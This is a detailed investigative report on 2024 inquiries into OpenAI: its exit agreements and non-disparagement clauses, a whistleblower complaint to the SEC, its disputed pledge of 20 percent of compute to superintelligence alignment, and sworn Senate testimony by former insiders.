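The lawmakers made two careless mistakes in their August letter. They dated the 4 June open letter to "last month", and they attributed Daniel Kokotajlo's loss of confidence in OpenAI, which he had expressed when he resigned, to the open letter's signatories as a group. These mistakes do not affect their questions, nearly all of which OpenAI could have answered from its own files.

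### The missing replies

The deadlines of 15 and 22 August passed without a published answer from OpenAI to either letter. OpenAI may still have responded, since companies often reply to congressional offices privately or brief staff there by telephone, and Grassley's aides were already in contact with OpenAI before he wrote.

Later records give little indication of whether OpenAI answered Senator Chuck Grassley's letter to Altman. The background note in a 2025 press release from his office, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, described the letter and the concerns it raised but did not mention a response. Grassley might have mentioned a satisfactory answer, and he would have had even more reason to mention a refusal while promoting a bill on the subject. The omission is about as consistent with a partial or private reply as with no reply.

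Members of Congress who are unhappy with an answer can say so publicly, as Representative Greg Casar did in 2026 after OpenAI replied to his questions about a set of cybersecurity incidents. He wrote back listing what the company had left out, called its unwillingness to provide the information "deeply concerning", and set a new deadline. The nearest equivalent in 2024 was the Warren–Trahan letter, from two lawmakers who had not signed the original questions.

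There is slightly firmer evidence on conflicts of interest. In May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026), asked OpenAI for every conflict-of-interest policy it had ever had for its directors and officers, all documents about its audit committee since 2015, and a briefing on the audit committee's work. Citing a Wall Street Journal article from the previous month, he wrote that OpenAI had not disclosed any details about the audit committee. Warren and Trahan had requested much of this information 21 months earlier. If OpenAI ever gave them the policy, it did so privately, and Comer's staff either did not know or wanted their own copy.

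## OpenAI's exit agreements and the complaint to the SEC

Former employees leaked OpenAI's contracts, which made them easier to check than most of what the company told Congress. On 17 May 2024, Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. In a passage that the blogger Willison quoted, Piper wrote that anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity. Piper's outlet, Vox, published a second report on 22 May with copies of key documents.

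### How the agreement worked

Staff received much of their pay as units, which give the holder a share of future profits, and held them through companies called Aestas. The rules for these units are in OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). For someone who resigned in early 2024, the process went like this:

1. The Aestas agreement already set a condition on leaving. A departing employee had 60 days to sign a general release, which is normally a promise not to sue over past events. Otherwise the company would cancel all the person's units, including vested ones.
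2. On resignation, the employee received a letter repeating the condition. OpenAI (2024) told the person that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep vested units.
3. OpenAI then supplied its own version of the release, which became void unless the employee signed it within seven days.
4. By signing, the employee gave up legal claims, including claims about whistleblowing and retaliation, and also agreed not to disparage the company and to keep the terms secret "now and forever".
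5. If the employee later broke the agreement, OpenAI could claim damages, legal fees and the units themselves. Disputes would mostly go to private arbitration.

The Aestas agreement required only a release of claims, but it let the company decide what "form and substance" of release was acceptable. OpenAI's version added a lifelong ban on criticizing the company. An employee who had read the equity rules carefully would have expected to give up the right to sue, but had little reason to expect the ban.

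The non-disparagement clause had no end date and no exception for true statements. It covered "disparaging" and "derogatory" remarks to any third party if the speaker made them "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Few people would want to risk their savings on a generous reading of those words that permitted sober criticism of a safety decision. Under the secrecy clause, a signer could show the terms only to a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, and was liable if any of them disclosed the terms.

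It is doubtful that a court would have enforced all of these terms. A contract generally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was letting people keep equity they had already earned. OpenAI could answer that the equity had always depended on signing a release. That is a fair defence of the waiver of claims, but a weaker one of the ban on criticism, which the Aestas agreement did not mention.

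### Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign the exit agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his vested equity at nearly $2 million. The equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

If he had signed, he would have kept the units and lost the right to criticise OpenAI or explain why he was silent. Under the written rules, refusing would reduce his units to zero after 60 days, backdated to the day he left, and he would have to repay any profits he had received on them since then. If he signed and later spoke out, he would be in breach and OpenAI could claim the units back.

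Because he refused to sign the release, he remained free to criticise OpenAI. He was also not bound by its secrecy clause, so he could tell people what the company had asked him to sign. His original confidentiality agreement still covered what he had learned at work.

Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI backed down after the press coverage. It later promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, which should have protected his. But he made his decision before that promise, and by their account the law gave him little protection.

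Most departing employees gave in, according to Vox. One asked for another week to review the documents, and a company representative replied that the employee had to sign the release within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told, "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". The representative added that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

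### Equity that its owner could not sell

One former employee declined the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and sent new papers, in which it warned that if he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events".

A person excluded from tender offers could lose almost as much money as one whose units were cancelled. Under the OpenAI agreement, holders could not transfer their units without the company's consent. The manager of Aestas, another OpenAI company, set the price in each tender offer and chose who could take part. One former employee recalled that OpenAI had not let staff donate their units to charity or give them to a colleague.

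Someone excluded from every sale would still have a right to a share of profits. But according to the first page of the agreement, the company "may never make a profit" and has no obligation to make one. A person in Kokotajlo's position could therefore have owned units worth $2 million on paper without a dependable way to turn them into money.

The agreement gave OpenAI other ways to penalise a critic. It could remove a former employee whose continued membership it judged in good faith to be "materially adverse" to its interests, and then cancel that person's vested units. Former employees told Vox they were nervous because OpenAI could give up one power and still have the others.

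When Vox asked whether OpenAI had excluded former employees from sales or planned to, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change. The answer covered people who had joined a competitor, but not those who had refused to sign or had criticised the company, the people Vox had asked about. Vox could not establish who had authorised the threat.

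Kwon's July reply to the senators did not settle whether the manager would keep the power to choose who may sell. OpenAI may have settled this internally, but it is not known to have published any contract term that gives up that power.

### What Altman and Kwon had signed

Altman apologised on 18 May, the day after Piper's first report. He wrote that "we have never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and that OpenAI would not do so if people refused to sign. He conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have," and said the company was already changing the documents.

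In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, Kwon acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019. He said the team had noticed it about a month earlier and that the delay was his responsibility.

Altman's signature appears three times at the end of the Aestas agreement, dated 10 April 2023. The clause that cancels a departing employee's units is on page 51. Altman is responsible for the clause because he signed the agreement, but chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have prepared, so his claim that he did not know about it could be true. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the agreement without his knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

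Kwon's position is more awkward because he signed the 2024 exit letter as general counsel. The short letter states plainly that people must sign a release to keep their vested units. The exact date is removed from the copy Vox published, so he may have signed it before the team noticed the problem. Even so, it is hard to see how he could have been unaware of the condition, though he may have failed to see how harsh it was.

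None of this contradicts OpenAI's claim that it never cancelled vested equity. William Saunders, who described a threat over equity in his Senate testimony in September, could also have been telling the truth. If an employee signed the exit agreement to protect their units, OpenAI had no reason to cancel them.

OpenAI also said that it had not taken equity even from people who refused to sign. If so, it had chosen not to apply its own written rule, under which cancellation was automatic. People deciding whether to sign had no way to know this, and the letter they received said that they must sign to keep what they had earned.

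### The release memo of May 2024

On 22 May, OpenAI told Vox that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and would release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". The next day, it promised former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees.

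Kwon kept the exception for mutual agreements in his July letter to the senators. The exception should not affect people who signed the standard release, because only the employee promises not to disparage in that document, but it would matter to anyone who had negotiated a separate, mutual agreement. There were probably few such people, though they may have included senior staff who knew a great deal. OpenAI has not said publicly how many there were.

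Former employees compared the emails they received in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post that invited them to say publicly if they were free to criticise the company. The wording varied:

- One email stated that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". An intention can change, though this wording appeared to cover the whole agreement, including the secrecy clause.
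- Another released the recipient from "any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision" but from nothing else. This is firmer, but it left the secrecy clause in place.

The second kind of email left one recipient free to criticise OpenAI but apparently still bound to hide that they had ever promised not to. They asked the company's human resources department for permission to mention the old agreement, and received it. Others may have kept quiet about their release because they had not thought to ask.

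Another former employee, who later worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, wondered whether an email had any legal force. The original release required both sides to sign a document to make any changes. The worry is reasonable but probably not serious in practice, because OpenAI would have found it very hard to sue a critic after telling that person in writing that it would not enforce the clause.

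### Four alleged breaches

The whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC was about people who might want to report OpenAI to the government, whereas Piper had written mainly about people who could not criticise the company in public.

The lawyer Stephen Kohn wrote the whistleblowers' letter of 1 July 2024 on behalf of one or more anonymous clients, who had already filed a formal complaint with supporting documents. The Washington Post made the letter public on 13 July in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*. Kohn's law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, listed the alleged violations in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). The complaint remains confidential, and its exhibits may include contracts other than the exit release that Vox published, but that release still helps in checking the four allegations.

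| Alleged violation | Nearest term in the 2024 exit release | OpenAI's best answer |
|---|---|---|
| The non-disparagement clause made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. | The clause covers statements to "any third party" and does not mention the SEC. | Another paragraph lets the employee give information to any state or federal agency. |
| Staff needed the company's consent to give confidential information to federal authorities. | The employee needs written consent from the chief operating officer to disclose any confidential information. | The same paragraph on agencies arguably overrides this. |
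| Staff had to keep secret agreements that were themselves unlawful. | The employee must keep the terms secret for life, with narrow exceptions. | The exceptions include legally protected rights that nobody can sign away. |
| Staff had to give up the financial rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers. | The employee gives up any "monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursues a claim on their behalf. | A later paragraph refers only to money from OpenAI, and the SEC pays its awards from its own fund. |

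The paragraph on government agencies seems to weaken the first two allegations, at least against this version of the contract. But it came several pages before the demand for the chief operating officer's consent, and an employee would have had to notice it and work out which of the two prevailed. Under the release, employees also had to notify human resources promptly if a court or agency ordered them to disclose something. A nervous employee could easily have concluded that OpenAI would have to be told about any contact with investigators.

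Kohn's clients asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure agreement and to make the company tell past and current staff about the violations and their right to report. They also asked for a fine for each improper agreement and an order requiring OpenAI to correct its "culture of secrecy".

### How the rule reaches a private company

The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17. The rule's current text, in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, begins "No person may take any action to impede" someone from contacting the agency's staff about a possible violation. Such actions include threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

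"No person" includes private companies, which can mislead both the investors who buy stakes in them and the employees who receive them. The OpenAI agreement opens with a notice that its units were not registered under the Securities Act of 1933, the federal law on selling securities.

The SEC had applied the rule to a private company less than a year earlier. Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company in Nebraska, had asked departing employees to give up any whistleblower award. In September 2023 it agreed to pay $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2023). Whistleblower Network News reported in *SEC Sanctions Privately Held Company for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* that only 22 people had signed the agreements, and described the case as the first of its kind against a private company.

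Monolith's contract resembled OpenAI's. It let former employees take part in government investigations but barred them from recovering money "awarded by any such governmental agency", as quoted in the National Law Review. OpenAI's release likewise allowed people to cooperate but removed a financial reason to do so. Monolith's contract referred more directly to money from an agency, so OpenAI would have had some room to argue. Even so, the fourth allegation was probably the whistleblowers' strongest.

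The whistleblowers did not need to show that the contracts had silenced anyone. The SEC penalised Monolith for its contract wording alone, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) noted that the agency found no evidence that the wording had discouraged any employee from reporting.

OpenAI's corrections in May would not necessarily have protected it from a sanction. Kohn pointed to the SEC's first such case, in 2015, when the agency sanctioned the engineering company KBR even though it had agreed to fix its wording and contact people who had signed. The SEC did take Monolith's corrections into account when setting its penalty, so OpenAI could have hoped for a smaller fine.

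A company willing to litigate might have challenged the rule itself. After seven more companies settled similar cases, the lawyer Keith Paul Bishop questioned in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?* whether the SEC had exceeded its authority. Settlements do not resolve that question, because no judge has to rule on it.

The rule also protects only reports about possible breaches of securities law, a limit that mattered a great deal to OpenAI's safety staff. An employee who reported that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would not be reporting such a breach unless OpenAI had also misled investors about the danger. Even a complete victory at the SEC would have left much of the open letter's complaint unaddressed.

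### No public action by the SEC

The SEC has not publicly announced any action against OpenAI over its agreements. This does not show that the agency rejected the complaint, because its investigations are confidential and it can close one without ever disclosing it. OpenAI has not publicly answered Grassley's question about SEC investigations.

The SEC had opened a separate civil investigation before the whistleblowers' letter. The American Bankruptcy Institute carried a report that SEC officials in New York had asked senior people at OpenAI to preserve documents, after the board accused Altman in November 2023 of not being "consistently candid". That investigation concerned Altman's candour, so it does not show that the SEC acted on the contracts.

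The SEC fined the retailer Foot Locker over its separation agreements on 22 May 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026), so a general loss of interest in the rule does not explain the lack of a case against OpenAI either. The SEC may have found OpenAI's paragraph on government agencies sufficient, may have decided that the company had already fixed the problem, or may still be investigating. No public evidence favours one of these explanations over the others.

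### How many people stayed silent?

The contracts prove what OpenAI demanded, and the emails show that its staff pressed people to agree. Neither can show how many people withheld criticism because of the agreements.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed more than 500 former employees who may have signed non-disparagement agreements, some of them in senior jobs at the US and British AI safety institutes. At that point, only five people on the list had publicly reported being released. The list gives the best available number of signers, but it is a rough upper estimate because it was based on public information about who had worked at OpenAI. Several people asked to be removed because they had never signed.

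The former employee at METR, who had signed, described a weaker effect. That person could not recall ever weighing the financial penalty when deciding what to say, and had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. They thought it probably had some effect, because they wanted a reputation for keeping agreements. They thought stronger pressures came from ordinary confidentiality agreements, the informal ways an AI company can make life harder for a critic or the critic's friends, and a wish to be seen as a neutral expert. This is the recollection of one person who had sold their equity the year before, and someone with $2 million still at stake might have felt very differently.

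In its May memo, OpenAI released former employees from the promise not to disparage it, but they still had a duty to protect its confidential information. A former employee who publicly called the company reckless could therefore still face a lawsuit for describing the internal test or memo that had led them to think so.

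## The pledge of 20 percent of computing power

Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's promise of computing power as they could the exit agreement that Vox published, because OpenAI has not released the figures needed to test it. Most of what they know comes from anonymous sources. Kahn, who wrote the fullest early account for Fortune in May 2024, explained that his sources feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both.

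### The wording of July 2023

OpenAI worded the pledge in two different ways when it announced the Superalignment team. In the opening lines, it wrote that it was starting the team and dedicating "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date to this effort". Further down the page, it again promised a fifth of the compute it had secured so far, but this time "over the next four years" and for the problem of "superintelligence alignment", meaning the alignment of AI much smarter than people.

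Readers could disagree about how much compute OpenAI had promised, how quickly it had to provide it, and who could use it.

Within weeks, Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, told Rob Wiblin in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the pledge meant 20 percent of all the compute OpenAI had access to at that point plus everything it had ordered. He gave the same definition in another podcast, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), where the host asked whether OpenAI would keep to the same proportion as it acquired more compute. Leike replied that it depended on how things went, since the team might need much less than OpenAI had promised, or it might "have to go back and ask for more". So the pledge covered a fixed amount, and the team would have to argue for any share of later purchases.

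Some accounts of the pledge did not make clear that it excluded future purchases. The South China Morning Post reported that the 20 percent would come from compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds as if it includes them. When Wiblin introduced his interview, he described the pledge as "20% of their computational resources", without giving a date.

The amount is also hard to estimate because it depends on how many chips OpenAI had on order. If it had ordered several years' worth in advance, it had promised far more than a fifth of the computing power it was running in July 2023.

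OpenAI apparently never settled the schedule with the team. One of Kahn's sources said nobody gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

### An example with invented numbers

OpenAI keeps its computing totals secret, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of computing capacity by July 2023, and that its capacity then doubled every year.

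| | Whole fleet | 20 percent of the July 2023 amount | Share of the fleet this represents | 20 percent of the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20 |
| July 2024 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 40 |
| July 2025 | 400 | 20 | 5% | 80 |
| July 2026 | 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 160 |

If the pledge covered the whole fleet, OpenAI should be spending 160 units on the problem by July 2026, but under Leike's definition it would owe at most 20.

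OpenAI could owe less than that, depending on the schedule. If it had to provide 20 percent of the original amount every year, it would owe 20 units a year. If it could spread the 20 percent evenly over the four years, it would owe only 5 units a year, which is about 0.6 percent of the 2026 fleet. If it provided 1 or 2 units a year for the first three years, it would owe between 14 and 17 units in the last one, or about 2 percent of a fleet of 800. When a company is growing this fast, waiting makes a fixed commitment a much smaller share of its computing power.

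There were also legitimate reasons to delay using the compute. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research, and then run it on a very large scale. Leike told Wiblin that none of the team's existing methods was "really ready to just be run at scale", and he told Filan that the team still had to work out how to use the compute wisely. Low use in the first year would therefore have been compatible with the plan. But the plan depended on the compute being available when researchers had a use for it.

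### Who could use the compute

OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, though the pledge is usually described, slightly inaccurately, as a promise to the Superalignment team. Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for solving the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". He explained that the team might develop a method, and another team that was good at scaling things up might then use much of the compute on it. OpenAI also wrote in the announcement that it expected "many teams to contribute".

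However, OpenAI's announcement did describe a particular problem, and said that the new team's work added to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse, disinformation and bias. The natural reading is that the 20 percent was for the new problem, whichever team worked on it, and that the older safety work already had its own resources.

The distinction could decide whether OpenAI kept its promise. Leike told Filan that aligning the company's current models had become a very large project across many teams, with probably more than a hundred people and perhaps hundreds. If all the compute for that project counted towards the 20 percent, OpenAI might have met the target without giving any extra compute to the problem it had announced. The two kinds of research are distinct but overlap somewhat, since Leike also hoped that his team's methods would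 help align GPT-5.

### What the team received

Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said the team never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its compute from the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between reassessments, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute. The sources said the company's leaders routinely refused the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

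The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage started. Five said it got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. One said the team had been short from the beginning. If so, the feud between Sutskever and Altman cannot fully explain the shortage.

The team still managed some research, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. But according to one source, the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

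Kahn's account is persuasive because his sources agreed on the team's total computing power as well as on the refusals. Refusals alone would prove little, since every research team at an AI company wants more chips. A TechCrunch report, which OODA Loop reproduced, quoted a person from the team as saying that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. That person may also have been one of Kahn's sources, so the two reports may not be independent.

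Two people have made similar complaints under their own names. In his resignation posts, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the previous few months and was "sometimes" short of compute. William Saunders told the Senate under oath in September 2024 that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". Neither gave a figure, and by "resources" Saunders could have meant staff as well as computing power.

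The only specific figure appeared in April 2026, when Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that reported the team got only around 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Tech Brew did not explain whether this was a share of the compute secured by July 2023 or of OpenAI's total at the time. Older chips generally do less work, so if the New Yorker's sources were counting chips, the team's share of OpenAI's computing power was even smaller.

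A figure of 1 to 2 percent is far too low if OpenAI pledged 20 percent every year, and still too low if it pledged 5. It also matches the slowest schedule that Kahn's source imagined, with nearly all of the compute arriving in the fourth year. OpenAI closed the team before its first year was over, so to meet the pledge, other researchers would have to use the rest on superintelligence alignment by July 2027. The team received far less than people expected, but it is harder to say whether OpenAI has broken the literal pledge, because the four years are not over.

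No figure for the Superalignment team's compute seems to have emerged from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, though the testimony covered emails, text messages and the private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Musk complained that OpenAI had turned from a charitable mission to making money, and the lawyers could argue about that without establishing how much compute one team received. The judge accepted the jury's advisory verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

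### How the pledge changed between question and answer

The senators began their list of requests with the compute pledge but did not repeat its terms. They asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". The Office of Senator Schatz linked to the original announcement and Kahn's article in a footnote, so the senators had access to the exact wording.

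In their paraphrase, "its computing resources" suggests OpenAI's whole fleet, which would raise the pledge in the invented example from 20 units to 160 in 2026. But "research on AI safety" is much broader than superintelligence alignment, so more of what OpenAI was already doing would count toward it.

In his reply of 31 July, Jason Kwon adopted the part of the senators' paraphrase that was easier for OpenAI to meet and corrected the harder part, the amount, without saying so. He wrote that OpenAI had promised AI safety at least 20 percent of the computing resources it "had secured", spread over several years. The words "had secured" restored the fixed amount in place of the larger one the senators had described. He added that OpenAI had "always" meant the promise to cover safety work throughout the company, rather than one team's work, and that the company was still keeping it.

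| | July 2023 announcement | Schatz letter | Kwon letter | Altman's post of 1 August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of what? | Compute secured to date | OpenAI's computing resources | Computing resources it "had secured" | "The computing resources" |
| Over what period? | Four years | None given | Several years | None given |
| For what? | Superintelligence alignment | Research on AI safety | AI safety across the company | Safety efforts across the company |

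Altman's version of the pledge was the loosest. Engadget quoted him introducing it with "as we said last july", but he left out both the fixed amount and the four-year period. Journalists left out the same details. The account NDTV (2024) carried says Kwon promised 20 percent of OpenAI's "computing resources" and does not mention July 2023. Anyone who relied on that article would have thought the company was promising a fifth of all its computing power.

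Kwon's answer does not contradict Kahn's reporting, because OpenAI could have given the Superalignment team almost no computing power while using a great deal of it for other safety work. Under Kwon's reading of the pledge, the team's complaints would not show that OpenAI had broken it.

By then, OpenAI had already started to describe its safety work in broader terms. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that when the company dissolved the team in May, it said it would integrate the work more deeply into its other research teams and had begun doing so "weeks ago". Altman and Brockman answered Leike's criticism with a post that Kahn described as putting much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. This is a different use of the compute from the one OpenAI had announced, though it may be a sensible research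 strategy. Once the team was gone, no single budget showed how much compute was going to the original problem.

### The charge of deception

Researcher Zach Stein-Perlman called the Kwon letter's answer on compute "straightforward gaslighting". He argued that OpenAI had announced the team and the compute in the same sentence, and that as far as he knew, everyone, including people at OpenAI, had understood the compute to be for the team.

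He later reread the longer sentence in the announcement and corrected himself, accepting that OpenAI had promised the compute to superintelligence alignment, not to the Superalignment team. He still thought the company had violated the spirit of the pledge by denying the team both compute and a plan for when it would get some. But he conceded that the literal wording might not oblige OpenAI to provide any compute until 2027.

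The correction was right, and Leike's interview with Wiblin supports it. "Gaslighting" is too strong a word for Kwon's statement that the pledge was not only for one team, because Leike had said much the same in public a year earlier. But neither the announcement nor Leike's interviews support Kwon's claim that OpenAI had "always" meant safety work in general. OpenAI's leaders may have privately had a broader purpose in mind, and a document from July 2023 could prove it, but they did not tell the public.

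Stein-Perlman also complained that Kwon's sentence was close to the most misleading way of saying that the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023. This is a little unfair to Kwon, who did include the words "had secured", and Altman's post was more misleading. But the senators Kwon was answering had plainly described a larger promise, and he could have corrected them with one more sentence.

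### The records that would settle it

OpenAI does not appear to have published an accounting of the pledge, either in total or year by year. In 2026 it published a different 20 percent figure. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a system that monitors the company's riskiest work and adds about 20 percent to the compute used by whatever it covers, whereas the pledge was for a share of the compute OpenAI had in 2023. The newer figure suggests that OpenAI can measure how much compute a safety measure uses, and will publish the result when it chooses to.

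An outsider would need several kinds of record to check the pledge:

- a list of the chips OpenAI could use on 5 July 2023, and of its purchase orders, to establish what 20 percent meant
- any internal document that set a schedule or defined which projects counted
- the quarterly compute budgets for each team since then, along with the flex requests and the decisions on them
- usage logs for the projects that OpenAI counted, broken down by type of chip

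The budgets would show how much computing power the Superalignment team was allowed to use, but not whether OpenAI kept its promise, because other teams' work could also count toward it. The most valuable evidence might be the document defining which projects counted. If OpenAI wrote it in July 2023 and included all safety work, Kwon's "always" would be accurate. If OpenAI wrote it only after the team disbanded, Stein-Perlman's original accusation would be much more credible.

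OpenAI could reasonably object to publishing some of this, because competitors would want to know its total stock of chips. But it could have given the senators a percentage and explained the calculation without revealing the total. That would have been a modest start toward informing the public, which Leike had told Filan "really deserves to know how well we're doing" on superintelligence alignment.

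The senators asked whether OpenAI planned to honour the pledge and what steps it had taken or would take, but they did not ask for any of these records. They requested the actual percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to honour the pledge. Kwon answered that it did, so he did not have to give a number. The senators' only request for documents, at the end of their letter, concerned the separate commitments to the White House.

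The senators would have done better to ask what share of the compute secured by 5 July 2023 OpenAI had used for superintelligence alignment in each quarter since, and which teams had used it. A simple yes would not have answered that question, though Kwon could still have declined to answer because the senators had no subpoena. Even an explicit request for records can fail when made by letter. In 2026, OpenAI did not release the logs that Representative Greg Casar had requested that way.

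## The sworn testimony of September 2024

The September hearing was the only one of the four inquiries of 2024 in which former OpenAI insiders answered lawmakers' questions in person and under oath. The subcommittee holding it could also subpoena records, unlike the lawmakers who wrote to OpenAI. It was the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in that Congress. Senator Richard Blumenthal presided, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024). His office had announced in *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that the hearing would explore "guardrails to protect consumers" and draw on the witnesses' first-hand experience.

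### The witnesses

Blumenthal swore in the four witnesses, according to the lightly edited text that Hendrix (2024) published in *Transcript*. No OpenAI executive testified.

- William Saunders had worked at OpenAI for three years, on the alignment team that later became the Superalignment team. He resigned in February 2024.
- Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, had sat on OpenAI's non-profit board from 2021 to November 2023.
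- Margaret Mitchell had been a researcher at Microsoft and then at Google, where she started a team on ethical AI. She now worked at the AI company Hugging Face.
- David Evan Harris had worked at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023, on election interference and responsible AI. He had since helped to draft state laws in California.

Neither Saunders nor Toner was still at OpenAI when it tested GPT-4o in the spring of 2024 or dissolved the Superalignment team that May, so neither could testify to those events first-hand. Toner had been on the board that dismissed Altman, which gave her some reason to judge him harshly, but her testimony about him was mild.

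The subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, said that executives had sat in the same seats and made "rosy predictions" in which they had a financial interest, and that the senators would now start to test those promises. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six hearings and found that senators often repeated the industry's hopeful claims without the original caveats. In May 2023, for example, Altman said that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that OpenAI's current systems could not. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

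All four witnesses on the September panel wanted Congress to do more about AI, and three of them praised the regulatory framework that Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed. No witness could speak for OpenAI or dispute what the others said about it.

### What Saunders had seen

In his most serious factual claim, Saunders testified that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's systems would have let him or hundreds of other employees get around access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

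Altman had given the same subcommittee a very different impression. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) states that OpenAI's security programme took insider threats into account and that the company had built controls to stop anyone copying its models out of its systems. Both men could have been telling the truth, because a company's own engineers may know how to get around the controls it has built.

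Knowing when the weakness that exposed GPT-4 existed would help show how misleading Altman's assurance was. He wrote that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, so the model existed by September 2022 at the latest. Saunders left in February 2024, so the weakness must have existed at some point between 2022 and early 2024. Altman testified in the middle of that period. His assurance was fair if OpenAI had already fixed the weakness, but if it was still there, he gave the senators a false sense of security, whether or not he knew about it.

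Saunders could probably have clarified this briefly, but no senator asked him when the weaknesses existed, whether he had reported them or what OpenAI did about them. His answer might also have supplied information missing from the Kwon letter, since the five senators had asked OpenAI whether employees had raised cybersecurity concerns and had received no reported answer.

He said he thought security had suffered because OpenAI wanted to maintain "research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt protections that would make more work for its researchers or slow them down.

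Saunders described a similar problem with releases. He said OpenAI would tell customers that a product would ship by a certain date, and only then work out how much safety work to do, "subject to office politics". This matches what the Washington Post reported about GPT-4o, but Saunders had left before that launch, so he was apparently describing an earlier pattern. His account is therefore useful as separate evidence, though it is vague, since he named no model and gave no dates. His job was research on understanding and controlling AI, so he may have learned about some release decisions from colleagues. The long testing period that Altman described for GPT-4 suggests that OpenAI did not rush every launch.

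He testified briefly about the Superalignment team's struggle for resources. He had been on the team until February, so he could speak directly about its earlier difficulties, but he left before its two leaders resigned in May.

Saunders also testified that OpenAI gave every departing employee a secret non-disparagement agreement, and that anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity. The documents that Vox published support his account of the terms.

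### A 10 percent chance of what?

At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked the witnesses to predict when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders replied that he had estimated at least a 10 percent chance of something that "could be catastrophically dangerous within about three years", and that many people inside OpenAI talked about similar odds.

Saunders estimated a 10 percent chance that someone would build a system capable of causing a catastrophe within three years. This is different from the chance of a catastrophe, because a company might keep such a system secure or decide not to release it. He did not explain how he arrived at the number. If he was counting from the day of the hearing, the three years end in September 2027.

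In his prepared statement, Saunders gave two reasons to expect fast progress, both about o1, a model OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. He said it had reached gold-medal level in an international computing competition he had trained for at school, and that it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He had resigned seven months before the announcement, so his description of o1 did not draw on his own work at the company.

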